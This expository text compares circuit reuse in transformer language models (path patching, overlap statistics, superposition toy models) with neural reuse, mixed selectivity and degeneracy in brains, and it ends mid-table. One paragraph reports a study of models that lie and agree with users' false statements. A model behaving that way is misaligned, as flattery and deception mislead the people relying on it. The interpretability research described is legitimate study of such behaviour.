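A magnetic pulse disturbs every neuron in its path, so researchers can't use it to tell whether one circuit serves both fingers and numbers. In a transformer, they can alter one attention head and hold the others constant. They have found many parts that serve several tasks, but the amount of sharing they report depends on which parts they count and how they select them.

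### One circuit for names and colours

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compares two tasks in GPT-2 Medium, an early language model with 384 attention heads. The first is the name task described earlier, with prompts that mention, for example, Matthew and Robert and end with "Robert gave a ring to". In the second, Colored Objects, the prompt lists items such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, then asks for the colour of the pencil. The prompts look quite different, but in both tasks the model has to choose one of several words in the prompt and repeat it.

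To find each circuit, they used path patching, which measures how strongly one component affects another directly.

1. Run the model on two prompts with different answers, such as one in which Robert gives the ring and one in which Matthew does, and store all the activations.
2. Run one prompt again, replacing a single head's output with its value from the other prompt. Keep later heads at their stored values, so that the change cannot reach the answer through them.
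3. Measure how far the answer shifts, and repeat for every head.
4. Take the heads with the largest effects and search in the same way for the earlier heads that influence them.

The MLPs recalculated as usual throughout, so these circuits contain only attention heads.

In both tasks, some heads detect a repeated word ("Robert" or "pencil"), and mover heads copy a word from the prompt into the answer. The tasks differ in the step between these two. In the name task, three inhibition heads steer the mover heads away from the repeated name, while a "negative mover" head directly lowers that name's score. In Colored Objects, three other heads gather information from the question and steer the mover heads towards the right colour. Blocking these three heads from reading the question cut accuracy from 49.6% to 35%, roughly the level of random guessing among three colours. Doing the same to randomly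 chosen heads made no difference.

The two circuits contained 32 different heads and shared 25 of them, or 78%. Of the other seven, four belonged only to the name circuit and three only to the Colored Objects circuit.

GPT-2 Medium always preferred the right name, but in Colored Objects it chose the right colour only about half the time. Its three inhibition heads were active in Colored Objects, but they spread their attention over all the colours. When Merullo and colleagues forced these heads and the negative mover head to attend only to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7%, with no new mistakes. Changing only the inhibition heads raised it to 81.5%, and changing only the negative mover head to 78.1%.

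This improvement is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers had to know the right answer to direct the heads at the wrong ones. The negative mover head lowers the score of whatever it attends to, so directing it at wrong answers was almost bound to help. The inhibition heads provide better evidence of a shared circuit, because they work mainly through other heads. After the change, the mover heads attended less to the wrong colours and contributed about three times as much to the right answer, as expected from the name circuit.

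The 78% figure is also not typical of two arbitrary tasks. Merullo and colleagues chose Colored Objects because it seemed to need a similar strategy. They also mapped two other tasks, and fewer of those components belonged to the Colored Objects circuit: 4 of 18 for predicting a plausible end year for a war, and 4 of 16 for naming capital cities.

The tasks shared fewer important heads in larger versions of the model. Of the ten most important heads for each task, five coincided in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. Yet several of the heads that copied names in GPT-2 XL also copied colours, though they were not among the most important for the colour task. This suggests that larger models have several heads able to do the same job, which is closer to degeneracy.

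### How much overlap to expect by chance

Any two large enough circuits will share some components. If one circuit has *a* components, another has *b*, and both are random selections from *N*, the expected number in common is

*a* × *b* / *N*

The name circuit has 25 + 4 = 29 heads and the Colored Objects circuit has 25 + 3 = 28, where 25 is the number of heads they share. If each circuit's heads were picked at random from the model's 384, the two would share about 29 × 28 / 384 ≈ 2.1 heads on average. That is about 4% of the roughly 55 different heads they would contain together, far below the 78% observed.

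This calculation assumes that every head is equally likely to be selected, which is unrealistic. If only 100 of the heads ever mattered much for any task, chance would give 8.1 shared heads and an overlap of 17%. The observed overlap is still higher than that, but a weaker result might not be.

*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) tests whether models use the same heads when they lie and when they agree with a user's false statement. It selects about √*N* of a model's *N* heads for each task, so roughly one would be shared by chance. It also compares the result with random selections that keep the number of heads in each layer the same, so that a general preference for certain layers is not mistaken for a shared circuit. In Llama-3.3-70B, the largest model tested, the shared heads were sufficient for the behaviour but not uniquely necessary for it.

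The selection threshold also affects the measured overlap. If researchers select a fraction *p* of components for each task, the overlap expected by chance is *p*/(2 − *p*), where overlap is the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in either.

| Components selected for each task | Overlap expected by chance |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 5% |
| 30% | 18% |
| 100% | 100% |

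Studies also use different denominators to report overlap. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) gives the chance overlap between two 1% selections as 0.01%, because it divides by all the units in the model. Dividing by the size of one selection gives 1% for the same amount of sharing.

### Whole blocks and single neurons

The size of the components makes an even larger difference. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) studied six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions, in five models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters. They looked for circuits made of attention heads and whole MLP blocks, then for circuits made of individual MLP neurons.

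| | Heads and MLP blocks | MLP neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of one example's circuit that recurs in at least half of the task's examples | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra accuracy lost when ablating a task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

Ablating one task's circuit of large components damaged the other tasks about as much as ablating their own circuits did. Ablating circuits of neurons caused much more task-specific damage, but few of the neurons recurred from one example to the next.

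Part of the overlap between the large circuits arises because a model has few MLP blocks and the search usually selects most of them. In Gemma 2 2B, for example, the addition circuit had about 24 components, all of them MLP blocks. The circuits for other tasks had about 23 components, mostly MLP blocks, and shared 20 with the addition circuit on average. Applied to all 234 of the model's heads and MLP blocks, the simple formula gives an expected overlap of only 24 × 23 / 234 ≈ 2.4. But if both circuits were chosen at random from the model's 26 MLP blocks, they would share about 24 × 23 / 26 ≈ 21, slightly more than the observed overlap.

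Both tasks may need those blocks, but this overlap is weak evidence that they use the same mechanism. Each block in Gemma 2 2B contains 9,216 neurons, so two tasks can depend on the same block without sharing any neurons, just as two tasks can activate separate populations of neurons in one large cortical region. Some shared heads may also have little to do with the content of a task. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits shared 14 MLP blocks and three heads. One of these heads gave 7.9 times as much attention to the start-of-text marker as to the rest of the prompt.

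Addition was partly an exception. Ablating the large components that belonged only to the addition circuit cut accuracy by 95% on addition and by 25% on other tasks.

Li and Subramani also compared two methods of finding circuits. For heads and MLP blocks, the circuits that the two methods found for the same task had an average overlap of only 0.23, while the circuits that one of the methods found for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56. An overlap score therefore means little unless both circuits come from the same method.

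### Shared components and shared connections

Two circuits can share all their components but none of their connections. Suppose that in one task, head A sends information to head C, and head B sends information to head D. In another task, A sends information to D, and B sends it to C. The overlap is 100% if we count heads but 0% if we count connections. Similarly, Anderson found that different kinds of task used overlapping brain regions but combined them differently.

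*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* compared the connections used for ten tasks in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Five tasks concerned the form of language, such as making verbs agree with their subjects, and five concerned its use, such as recalling capitals or keeping track of objects. The median overlap between pairs of tasks was 0.11, low but well above chance. The median for pairs of form tasks was only slightly higher, at 0.15, so there was little sign of a single set of connections for language.

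Two circuits of very different sizes cannot score high on this measure. The agreement circuit contained 0.71% of a model's connections on average, and the Colored Objects circuit contained 3.00%. Even if the larger circuit included all of the smaller one, their score would be only 0.71 / 3.00 ≈ 0.24. Researchers can instead report recall, the share of one circuit that also belongs to the other.

Even circuits for versions of the same task can differ considerably. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared circuits made of the top 5% of connections and found average overlaps of 0.30 to 0.66 between variants of a task. These overlaps are not directly comparable with those in the ten-task study because the circuit sizes differ. Still, an overlap of 1 is probably an unrealistic standard for calling two circuits the same.

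A different approach is to test whether the circuit for one task can perform another. Researchers run the second task normally inside the first task's circuit, and give all other connections their values from an altered prompt with a different answer. They then calculate cross-task faithfulness:

faithfulness = (score with the borrowed circuit − score on the altered prompt) / (normal score − score on the altered prompt)

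If the right answer normally leads the wrong one by 4 points, trails it by 4 on the altered prompt, and leads by 2 with the borrowed circuit, faithfulness is (2 + 4) / (4 + 4) = 0.75. By this measure, the ten tasks did divide into two groups. Circuits for the form of language performed other tasks about form better than tasks about use, and circuits for use did better on other tasks about use. Performance can depend more on a few connections than on many others, which could explain why the two measures disagree.

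### Brain localizers in language models

The language localizer described earlier selects units by their activity instead of searching for circuits. AlKhamissi and colleagues applied it to the residual stream after every layer. In Llama-3-8B, for example, the residual stream has 4,096 values after each of the 32 layers, which gives 131,072 units to choose from.

The selected units resembled the brain's language areas in some other respects. They responded most strongly to ordinary sentences, and responded more to natural language than to equations or computer code. Randomly chosen units had a different pattern. The damage from ablating just 0.125% of units averaged about 0.8 standard deviations, compared with 0.1 for random units, but some language tests suffered much more than others. Judging whether a sentence was acceptable depended heavily on the language units, while judging whether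 a passage answered a question did so much less. (The concern about units with extreme values applies to all these ablations.)

AlKhamissi and colleagues also tried localizers for two other brain systems. They compared hard and easy arithmetic for the multiple-demand system, and stories about false beliefs with stories about outdated photographs for the system involved in reasoning about other minds. Only three of ten models had units specialized for demanding tasks, and four had units specialized for social reasoning.

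Larger models did not give clearer results. Jamaa and colleagues tested 11 language models and 5 models that also process images, with 3 to 90 billion parameters. They compared ablating the selected units with two controls, ablating random units and ablating the least active units. Ablating the selected units did not do significantly more damage than both controls on any of the six benchmarks.

*On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) had more success, using 20 models and several localizers for social reasoning. Ablating the selected units also impaired performance on pragmatic tasks, which involve working out what a speaker means beyond the literal words. The study concludes that the two abilities share some units. This is plausible, since working out what someone means often requires working out what they believe, but the conflict with Jamaa and colleagues' results suggests that the finding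 depends on the choice of localizer and tests.

Selecting units by their estimated effect on performance may be more reliable. Wu and colleagues selected neurons this way for Chinese and English in 17 models. Few of the models passed the strict test for a double dissociation, but when they combined the results for both languages, ablating the neurons selected for a language damaged that language more than the other in all 17.

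Using localizers to test whether reasoning and language share units is also harder in language models than in people. Someone with aphasia may still solve an arithmetic problem written in digits, but a language model receives every problem as text, so ablating its language units can stop it from processing the question. If the model then fails at reasoning, that is poor evidence that reasoning and language share units.

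### The same operation in different contexts

A head that takes part in several tasks may perform the same operation in all of them, as Anderson once expected of brain regions. Mover heads are a good candidate, because they can be described as carrying information from the position they attend to into the answer. In two tasks they copy a word, either a name or a colour. Some of the same heads also help name capital cities, where they attend to "France" and promote "Paris". This is not copying a word, but it fits the description because earlier MLPs have already added information about France at that position. The description also distinguishes mover heads from heads that detect repetition.

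The inhibition heads are less clear-cut. *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes what a head responds to from how its output affects later components. Both seemed to change between tasks for the inhibition heads in GPT-2 Medium. The heads attended to repeated names in one task and to colours that had not been repeated in the other, where they also failed to steer the mover heads usefully. But when the researchers corrected where the inhibition heads attended, they had the expected effect on the mover heads. This is consistent with the inhibition heads performing the same operation in both tasks but receiving the wrong input in the second.

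Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes features of its model Claude 3.5 Haiku that are active for particular sums, such as a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. The same features are active in text that calls for the same sum without stating it, such as a journal citation whose year can be calculated from the volume number. If a journal has published one volume a year since 1960, for example, volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995.

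This looks like one working with many uses. Unlike "sensorimotor integration", the description is specific enough to test, because it specifies which inputs should activate the feature and which final digit should follow. However, a feature can be a pattern across many neurons, so it can have a constant role even if no single neuron or head does. In Gemma 2 2B, Li and Subramani found that, on average, 41% of the features in one addition problem's circuit also appeared in the circuits for at least half of the problems, compared with 4% of the neurons. The Claude example also doesn't show whether the feature arose for explicit sums and later acquired other uses. That question is easier to study in models that learn addition before subtraction.

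There was weaker support for a broader proposal that a model might use the same circuit to work out the structure of arithmetic expressions and sentences. Both "2 * 1 + 3" and "many students study" have parts within parts. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, tested this proposal in five models with up to 8 billion parameters. Arithmetic in digits and in number words used similar circuits, but spelling out an expression without calculating it used a different one, so the circuit depended more on the operation required than on the symbols in the prompt.

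Neither the circuit for identifying which part of an expression to calculate first nor the circuit for the corresponding sentence task could do the other's task. The same was true when Kisako and colleagues tried larger circuits and circuits just large enough to perform their own task. The arithmetic circuit also transferred imperfectly to ordinary calculation. The researchers suggest that the models may calculate several terms at once instead of working out the order first. Arithmetic would then not need the operation it was supposed to share with language.

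## Limited capacity as a cause of sharing

Scarcity is a common explanation for sharing in both brains and neural networks. Anderson thinks evolution often reuses existing circuits because new ones take a lot of resources to evolve. Many interpretability researchers think neurons respond to unrelated things because a network has to represent more features than it has neurons. The explanation for networks is more precise because researchers can observe this sharing in a network small enough to analyse completely. But neurons can also become polysemantic without any shortage, and a brain can run short of several different resources.

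### Storing more features than there are dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained tiny networks to squeeze a long list of numbers through a narrow layer and then reconstruct it. Each number stands for a feature, such as a floppy ear in a picture. It is zero with probability *S*, called the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network has two steps:

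*h* = *Wx*

*x′* = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*)

Here *x* is the list of features and *h* is the shorter list in the narrow layer. Each column of *W* is the direction that represents one feature. Multiplying by *W*ᵀ, which is *W* with its rows and columns swapped, measures how far *h* points along each of those directions. The network then adds an adjustable offset *b* to each result, and ReLU replaces any negative numbers with zero. Training minimizes the loss

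*L* = Σ *I*(*i*) (*x*(*i*) − *x′*(*i*))²

over all features and training examples, where *I*(*i*) is the importance of feature *i*.

Representing another feature reduces the error on that feature. But if its direction isn't perpendicular to the others, it also disturbs their readings, which is called interference. Without the ReLU, interference always adds at least as much error as representing the extra feature removes, so the network stores only as many features as it has dimensions. With the ReLU, the network still stores only that many if most features are present most of the time. As features become rarer, it begins to store more of them than it has dimensions, which is called superposition.

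The simplest case has two features and one dimension. In their survey of superposition, Shi and colleagues consider a version where each feature is either 0 or 1. The network stores the first feature minus the second, so a positive number means the first is present and a negative number means the second is. This fails only when both are present, because they cancel out and the network misses both. If each feature is present with probability *p*, independently of the other, the expected error is 2*p*². Giving the dimension to one feature and ignoring the other has an expected error of *p*. Sharing the dimension is therefore better whenever *p* is below one half, and when *p* is 0.01 its error is one fiftieth as large.

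### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage and colleagues also trained a network to represent five features of unequal importance in only two dimensions. When the features were usually present, it represented the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and left out the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four features as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, with their directions forming a pentagon.

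In a regular pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so their overlap is cos 72° ≈ 0.31. Non-neighbouring directions are 144 degrees apart, with an overlap of cos 144° ≈ −0.81. If only feature 1 is present, with a value of 1, the five readings before the offset and the ReLU are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31.

The ReLU removes the two negative readings. A negative offset can remove the two readings of 0.31, but it also lowers the correct reading, so the network needs larger weights to compensate. Multiplying every reading by 1.45 and then subtracting 0.45 gives exactly the right output for a single feature with a value of 1. A single feature with a value of 0.5 would come out as about 0.28, so a network that handles a range of values has to trade accuracy at some values for accuracy at others. The next table applies this correction to one feature and to two pairs.

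| Features present | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 | Output 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 (neighbours) | 1.45 | 1.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 (not neighbours) | 0 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When two neighbouring features are active together, the network's output for each is too strong. The error is much worse when features 1 and 3 are active together, because the network outputs neither of them and instead outputs feature 2, which is absent.

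Whether this matters depends on how often two features coincide. If the five features occur independently, the chances are as follows.

| Chance that each feature is present | None present | Exactly one | Two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 16% | 81% |
| 10% | 59% | 33% | 8% |
| 1% | 95.1% | 4.8% | 0.1% |

A network that drops three of the five features makes an error whenever one of those three appears, while a network that arranges all five in a pentagon makes serious errors only when features appear together. As individual features become rarer, these coincidences become rarer much faster.

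Sharing causes little interference when the uses seldom coincide. Elhage and colleagues found that their networks tended to use perpendicular directions for features that always appeared together, and opposite directions for features that never did. Anderson similarly argued that tasks can share a brain circuit because they usually use it at different times.

Two dimensions are also unusually cramped. For *n* directions in *m* dimensions, the largest overlap between any two, ignoring its sign, is at least

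√((*n* − *m*) / (*m*(*n* − 1)))

For 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, this lower limit is only 0.03. Small overlaps can still add up when many features are present at once.

### How many features can be present at once

Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, ask when a network of this kind can identify exactly which features are present. In their example, red, green and blue are directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. A dark red, with one third of full red and no green or blue, then maps to the same point as a salmon pink with full red, two-thirds green and two-thirds blue, so no later processing can tell them apart. But if every colour contains at most two of the three ingredients, each point corresponds to only one colour.

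Their theorems concern a layer with *d* neurons and *n* features, each either on or off. If the features that are on are a random selection and the directions are well spread out, the network can almost always identify them when their expected number is at most on the order of *d* / log *n*. If the network must succeed for every possible selection, the limit falls to the order of √*d* for the most evenly spread directions. With 10,000 neurons and a million features, *d* / log *n* is about 720 and √*d* is 100. These figures leave out constant factors, so they show how the limits grow rather than what a real layer can hold.

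The first limit depends on the total number of features only through its logarithm, so a layer can represent a very large number of features as long as few are active at once. However, Shi and colleagues describe results showing that networks need more neurons to compute many new features than to store them.

Scarcity also doesn't guarantee sharing. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's survey describes an experiment in which they trained 50 neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 features. With the usual squared error, the network handled half of the features and dropped the rest. When the loss penalized large errors more heavily, the network shared its neurons instead. With the fourth power of the error, each feature used 5 to 7 neurons and each neuron contributed to 10 to 12 features. The shortage of neurons was the same in both cases, so the loss determined whether the network shared neurons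 or dropped features.

### Other reasons for polysemantic neurons

Barez and colleagues stress that superposition is still a hypothesis about large language models. Some of the best evidence comes from a 2023 study by Gurnee and colleagues, summarized by Shi and colleagues. In the early layers of a language model, single neurons responded to a particular compound word and to unrelated phrases. Adding the activations of three of these neurons separated one compound word from other combinations of its tokens almost perfectly. We would expect this pattern from superposition, but the study did not show that the model had more features than neurons.

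Polysemantic neurons are weak evidence for superposition because they can arise in several other ways, including the rotation mentioned earlier. Suppose a layer has two neurons and two features, with perpendicular feature directions at 45 degrees to the neurons. Each feature then changes both neurons by 0.71 of its value, so both neurons look polysemantic. Adding their activations recovers one feature and subtracting them recovers the other, up to a constant factor, with no interference. Such a rotation is most plausible in the residual stream, where features have no particular reason to line up with individual coordinates.

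Training can also produce shared neurons by accident, even when a network has enough neurons for every feature, as Lecomte and colleagues (2024) show in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*. Random starting weights can link two features to the same neuron, and training then strengthens the overlap. Such accidents needn't be rare. If each of 100 features starts out linked at random to one of 1,000 neurons, each of the 4,950 pairs of features has a 1 in 1,000 chance of sharing a neuron. We should expect about five pairs to do so, even though there are ten times as many neurons as features.

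A network may also compute each feature with a group of neurons, and these groups may overlap. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, call the groups feature channels. For example, a network can detect that two inputs are both present by connecting them to the same few neurons. Each neuron adds the inputs and subtracts 1, so it is active only if both are present. Adler et al. found feature channels in the weights of small networks trained on logical formulas. The groups can overlap even when a layer has no more features than neurons. Six features that each use three neurons would need 18 neurons to avoid sharing, so in a layer of ten, some features must share neurons.

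Using several neurons per feature can protect a network from noise. Marshall and Kirchner (2024), in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, analysed dropout, a training method that randomly erases some neurons in each layer. If dropout erases 10% of the neurons in each of ten layers, a code without redundancy keeps 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of its capacity, while an error-correcting code keeps about 90%. On this account, neurons take part in many codes because this makes the network more reliable, but the redundancy reduces how much the network can represent.

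Some neurons may also look polysemantic because researchers count one feature as two. A neuron that responds to "bank" in sentences about money and about rivers might be responding to the word itself. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, tested this with 407 ambiguous words in nine models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters. In all nine, the active neurons overlapped more when the same word had different meanings than when different words had the same meaning. In the largest model, the average similarity was 0.117 for the same word and 0.076 for the same meaning.

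The problem also affects sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to separate mixed features. Of the autoencoder features active for ambiguous words, 18% to 36% did not distinguish between a word's meanings, and an autoencoder four times as large did no better. One feature was active for 232 different words, including "foot", "church" and "dance", without distinguishing between each word's meanings, although its automatic label described adjectives and adverbs of sound or scale.

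It is less clear how many polysemantic neurons this explains. Among sentences with ambiguous words, about 57% of the pairs that activated a supposedly polysemantic neuron shared a word. But when Ait Hou and Hwa corrected the standard score, they reclassified only 6.5% of the neurons it had flagged in one layer of GPT-2, and 10.4% averaged over all layers. They regard this as a minimum because they corrected only for the 50 neurons that responded most reliably to each word. Shared words can't explain the image classifier's neuron for lipstick and wild boar.

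These causes can all operate in the same model. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much each contributes in a trained network. Adding neurons is a poor test, because sharing would continue even if scarcity caused it. In the toy model, doubling the number of dimensions doubled the number of features stored, as long as many more features remained unstored. Training the same network from several random starting points may be more useful. Accidental pairings should change each time, while pairings due to superposition should partly repeat, because they depend on which features occur together.

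### Three kinds of scarcity in brains

In brains, "limited capacity" can refer to three different pressures.

- New circuits are expensive to evolve. This is the pressure behind Anderson's massive redeployment hypothesis.
- Wiring and activity are expensive to maintain. Connections take up space and material, and active neurons use energy.
- A fixed number of neurons can represent only so much at once. This is the pressure in the toy model.

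Limited capacity and the difficulty of evolving new circuits predict different kinds of sharing. If new circuits are hard to evolve, a new ability should use whatever existing parts suit it, even if they are far apart. This could happen even in a brain with plenty of spare neurons, if the main obstacle is finding a new design rather than growing more tissue. A transformer trained from scratch has no close counterpart to this obstacle, since all its neurons exist from the start and training adjusts them together.

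The need to limit wiring favours keeping the parts of a circuit close together, which can discourage sharing. Suppose two tasks use areas 10 units apart, and each needs a connection to a certain kind of neuron. One shared neuron next to the first area needs 1 unit of wire to reach that area and 10 to reach the other, or 11 in total. Two neurons, one beside each area, need only 2 units. Sharing saves resources only if an extra neuron uses more than 9 units of wire would. Anderson's finding that language uses widely scattered regions therefore suggests that some other pressure outweighed the need to limit wiring.

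The energy used by neural activity doesn't clearly favour sharing either. A neuron dedicated to a rare feature is silent most of the time, so it uses little energy for signalling. Shi and colleagues discuss a similar argument that Elhage and colleagues made about artificial networks. If a network used compute only for the neurons active on each input, it could replace a polysemantic neuron with several dedicated ones without using more compute. Mixture-of-experts models, which run only part of the network for each token, should therefore have less superposition, but Shi and colleagues found no direct test of this. The argument doesn't fully apply to brains, because the body still has to grow, connect and feed a silent neuron.

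Limited capacity for representation should cause single neurons to mix features, and should cause errors when several features occur together. Evidence about whole cortical regions can't show this. Recordings from single neurons are more relevant and do show mixing, though the mixing may serve a quite different purpose.

### Neurons that respond to combinations

Many neurons in the prefrontal cortex respond to combinations of task variables, such as a particular picture under a particular rule. This is called mixed selectivity. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) treats the term as neuroscience's usual name for polysemanticity, citing a review by Fusi and colleagues. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (Liu, Issa and colleagues, 2026) also equates the two, and considers polysemanticity a typical result of superposition.

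The best-known explanation of mixed selectivity does not depend on limited capacity. Suppose a monkey should press a lever when it notices a light or a tone, but not when it notices both. One neuron responds to the light and another to the tone. A later neuron takes a weighted sum of their activity, with any weights we choose, and triggers a press if the sum is above a threshold.

No choice of weights works. If the light contributes *a* and the tone contributes *b*, then *a* and *b* must each be above the threshold, while *a* + *b* and zero must both be below it. This is impossible because the first pair would have to total more than twice the threshold and the second pair less, yet both pairs total *a* + *b*. A third neuron that responds only when the light and tone occur together solves the problem.

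| Stimulus | Light neuron | Tone neuron | Combination neuron | Light + tone − 2 × combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Light | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Tone | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

With two neurons, the four situations are the corners of a square, and no straight line separates one pair of opposite corners from the other. The third neuron moves one corner out of the plane, so a flat surface can separate any group of corners from the rest. A later neuron could therefore learn a different rule, such as pressing only when the light and the tone occur together, by changing its weights. The third neuron has to respond nonlinearly to the combination, because a neuron that just added the light and the tone would leave all four points in a plane.

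Mixed selectivity uses more neurons than there are variables, spreading a few variables over many dimensions so that simple readouts can use them flexibly. Superposition does the opposite and packs many features into few dimensions.

Shi and colleagues report that Rigotti and colleagues tested this idea in 2013 with recordings from prefrontal neurons. The recorded activity reached the highest number of dimensions the task allowed, but a simulated population with the same amount of noise, in which each neuron responded to only one variable, did not. To reach that maximum, the researchers had to enlarge the population by resampling the recorded neurons, so the result is partly an extrapolation.

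Mixing can also make the original variables harder to recover. Orhan and Ma (2015), also in that survey, modeled neurons that average over the variables and found that mixing reduced the accuracy of recovery more than halving the strength of the neurons' responses did. Mixing may therefore suit a brain that has to respond to combinations of variables better than one that has to recover each variable separately. Superposition in the toy model relies on most features being absent, whereas in Orhan and Ma's model every variable has a value on every trial.

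Shi and colleagues describe a result by Hänni and colleagues in which a simple readout from suitable random networks can detect every pair of inputs that are present together. Neurons with random connections could therefore provide some mixed selectivity without any pressure to produce it, so high dimensionality isn't proof that the brain evolved or learned mixing for flexibility.

Mixed selectivity and superposition may still both occur in the brain. Ivanitskiy and colleagues mention a human neuron, known for responding to pictures of the actor Jennifer Aniston, that also responded to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in a sitcom. The neuron might represent the sitcom or an association between the two actors. It differs from the lipstick and wild boar neuron because its two subjects have an obvious connection.

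Marshall and Kirchner offer indirect evidence about whether the cortex uses all its capacity. They ranked independent patterns of activity by how much each one varied, then measured how quickly the variation fell with rank. A steep decline means that a few patterns account for most of the variation, which makes the code redundant. Earlier studies of the visual cortex in mice and macaques found that variation falls faster than in inverse proportion to rank, so the tenth pattern varies less than a tenth as much as the first. The decline was gentler in the middle layers of an image network trained without dropout, but with 20% dropout it was close to the rate in those animals. This suggests that the visual cortex gives up some capacity to be more reliable. However, natural images show roughly the same decline, so the activity may partly reflect what the animals saw.

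If brains use superposition, they are harder to compare with neural networks. Liu and colleagues show that two systems with the same features can look very different if they pack those features into neurons differently. If each system packed 1,000 features into 100 neurons at random, independently of the other, two common similarity measures would average about 0.1, where 1 means identical. We could then learn little from a low score about whether a brain and a network represent the same things.

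### Networks that pay for their connections

Standard transformers aren't penalised for long connections. *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures* (Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman, 2026) points out that electronic links carry far more information than nerve fibres, with less delay. A transformer therefore gains little from keeping related components close together. Its neurons have no meaningful positions within a layer anyway, because reordering them along with their connections doesn't change the network's behaviour.

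Researchers can add a cost artificially by assigning positions to the neurons. In simplified form, training then minimizes

task error + *λ* × Σ (length of connection × size of its weight)

where *λ* sets the price of wiring. A long connection survives only if it reduces the task error enough to justify its cost. Seet and colleagues describe a method of this kind called Brain-Inspired Modular Training. It made networks more modular and easier to interpret, with slightly worse performance. This supports the idea that wiring costs can produce localization without anyone deciding in advance where each function should go. But the experiments used only small tasks, so they don't show that the same cost would separate the functions of a large language model.

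In a different experiment, Kong and colleagues (2026, reviewed by Shi and colleagues) split each neuron into several with fewer connections each, keeping the total number of connections constant. On logical tasks, this made neurons less polysemantic and improved accuracy, most of all in networks where each neuron had served many features. The improvement fits the idea that features had been competing for neurons. Splitting the connections at random worked nearly as well, so the networks seemed to benefit mainly from having more neurons with fewer connections each, and much less from sorting features carefully.

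## Different structures with the same function in nervous systems

Nervous systems seem to have many different structures that can serve the same function. Some patients keep an ability after losing tissue that contributed to it, and differently tuned circuits can produce nearly the same rhythm. Scarcity may explain why one part serves several functions, but it can't explain this degeneracy, since every spare part uses resources. Degeneracy also weakens a basic inference in neuropsychology, that a region doesn't contribute to a task if losing it causes no deficit.

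### Synonyms in the genetic code

Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally argued in a 2001 review that degeneracy occurs at every level of biology. The genetic code is the standard first example. Three consecutive DNA bases specify one amino acid, the building block of proteins. As *Design Principles for Neurorobotics* explains, four bases allow 4³ = 64 triplets, but the proteins in the human body use only 20 amino acids, so different triplets often specify the same amino acid.

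TCT and AGT, for example, both specify the amino acid serine. If a mutation changes the middle letter to A, TCT becomes TAT, which specifies tyrosine, and AGT becomes AAT, which specifies asparagine. The two triplets are equivalent until a mutation occurs, and then they have different effects. Two copies of TCT would be merely redundant, because that mutation would change both in the same way.

*Degeneracy* (Whitacre, 2010) gives an example from metabolism. Cells can break down glucose through two chemical pathways, and either can substitute for the other if necessary, although their overall effects differ.

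Whitacre also explains why partial overlap can protect a system better than copies do. Suppose a kitchen has one cook who makes soup or salad, one who makes salad or fish, and one who makes fish or bread. If bread orders surge while soup orders fall, the third cook can move to bread, the second to fish and the first to salad. Spare capacity for soup then helps meet the demand for bread, even though no cook can make both. If each cook could make only one dish, a spare soup cook couldn't help with anything else.

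### Measuring overlap with information theory

In 1999 Giulio Tononi, Olaf Sporns and Edelman proposed ways to measure both properties, which Paclet and Duprat (2026), in *Degeneracy along the sensorimotor hierarchy*, apply to the control of movement. The measures use mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

MI(*X*; *O*) = *H*(*X*) + *H*(*O*) − *H*(*X*, *O*)

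Here *X* is the state of some components, *O* is the system's output, and *H* is entropy, the amount of uncertainty. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and two independent fair coins have 2 bits in total.

Mutual information is the same in both directions, so it doesn't show whether a component drives the output or merely receives a signal about it. Tononi and his co-authors therefore injected random noise into chosen components and held the others steady. Any information the chosen components then share with the output must come from their effect on it. The symbol MIᴾ marks values measured this way.

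Redundancy is the sum of what the *n* components contribute one at a time, minus what they contribute together:

*R* = Σ MIᴾ(*X*(*i*); *O*) − MIᴾ(*X*; *O*)

Degeneracy compares groups of every size with a straight line:

*D* = Σ [ ⟨MIᴾ(*k*)⟩ − (*k*/*n*) MIᴾ(*X*; *O*) ]

The sum runs over group sizes *k* from 1 to *n*, and ⟨MIᴾ(*k*)⟩ is the average over all groups of *k* components. *D* is positive if a group of half the components typically has more than half of the whole system's influence on the output.

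An example with four light switches is small enough to work through by hand. Flipping a switch always toggles the lamps connected to it. We perturb some of the switches by setting them at random, and leave the rest alone.

| Wiring | One switch | Two | Three | Four | *R* | *D* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
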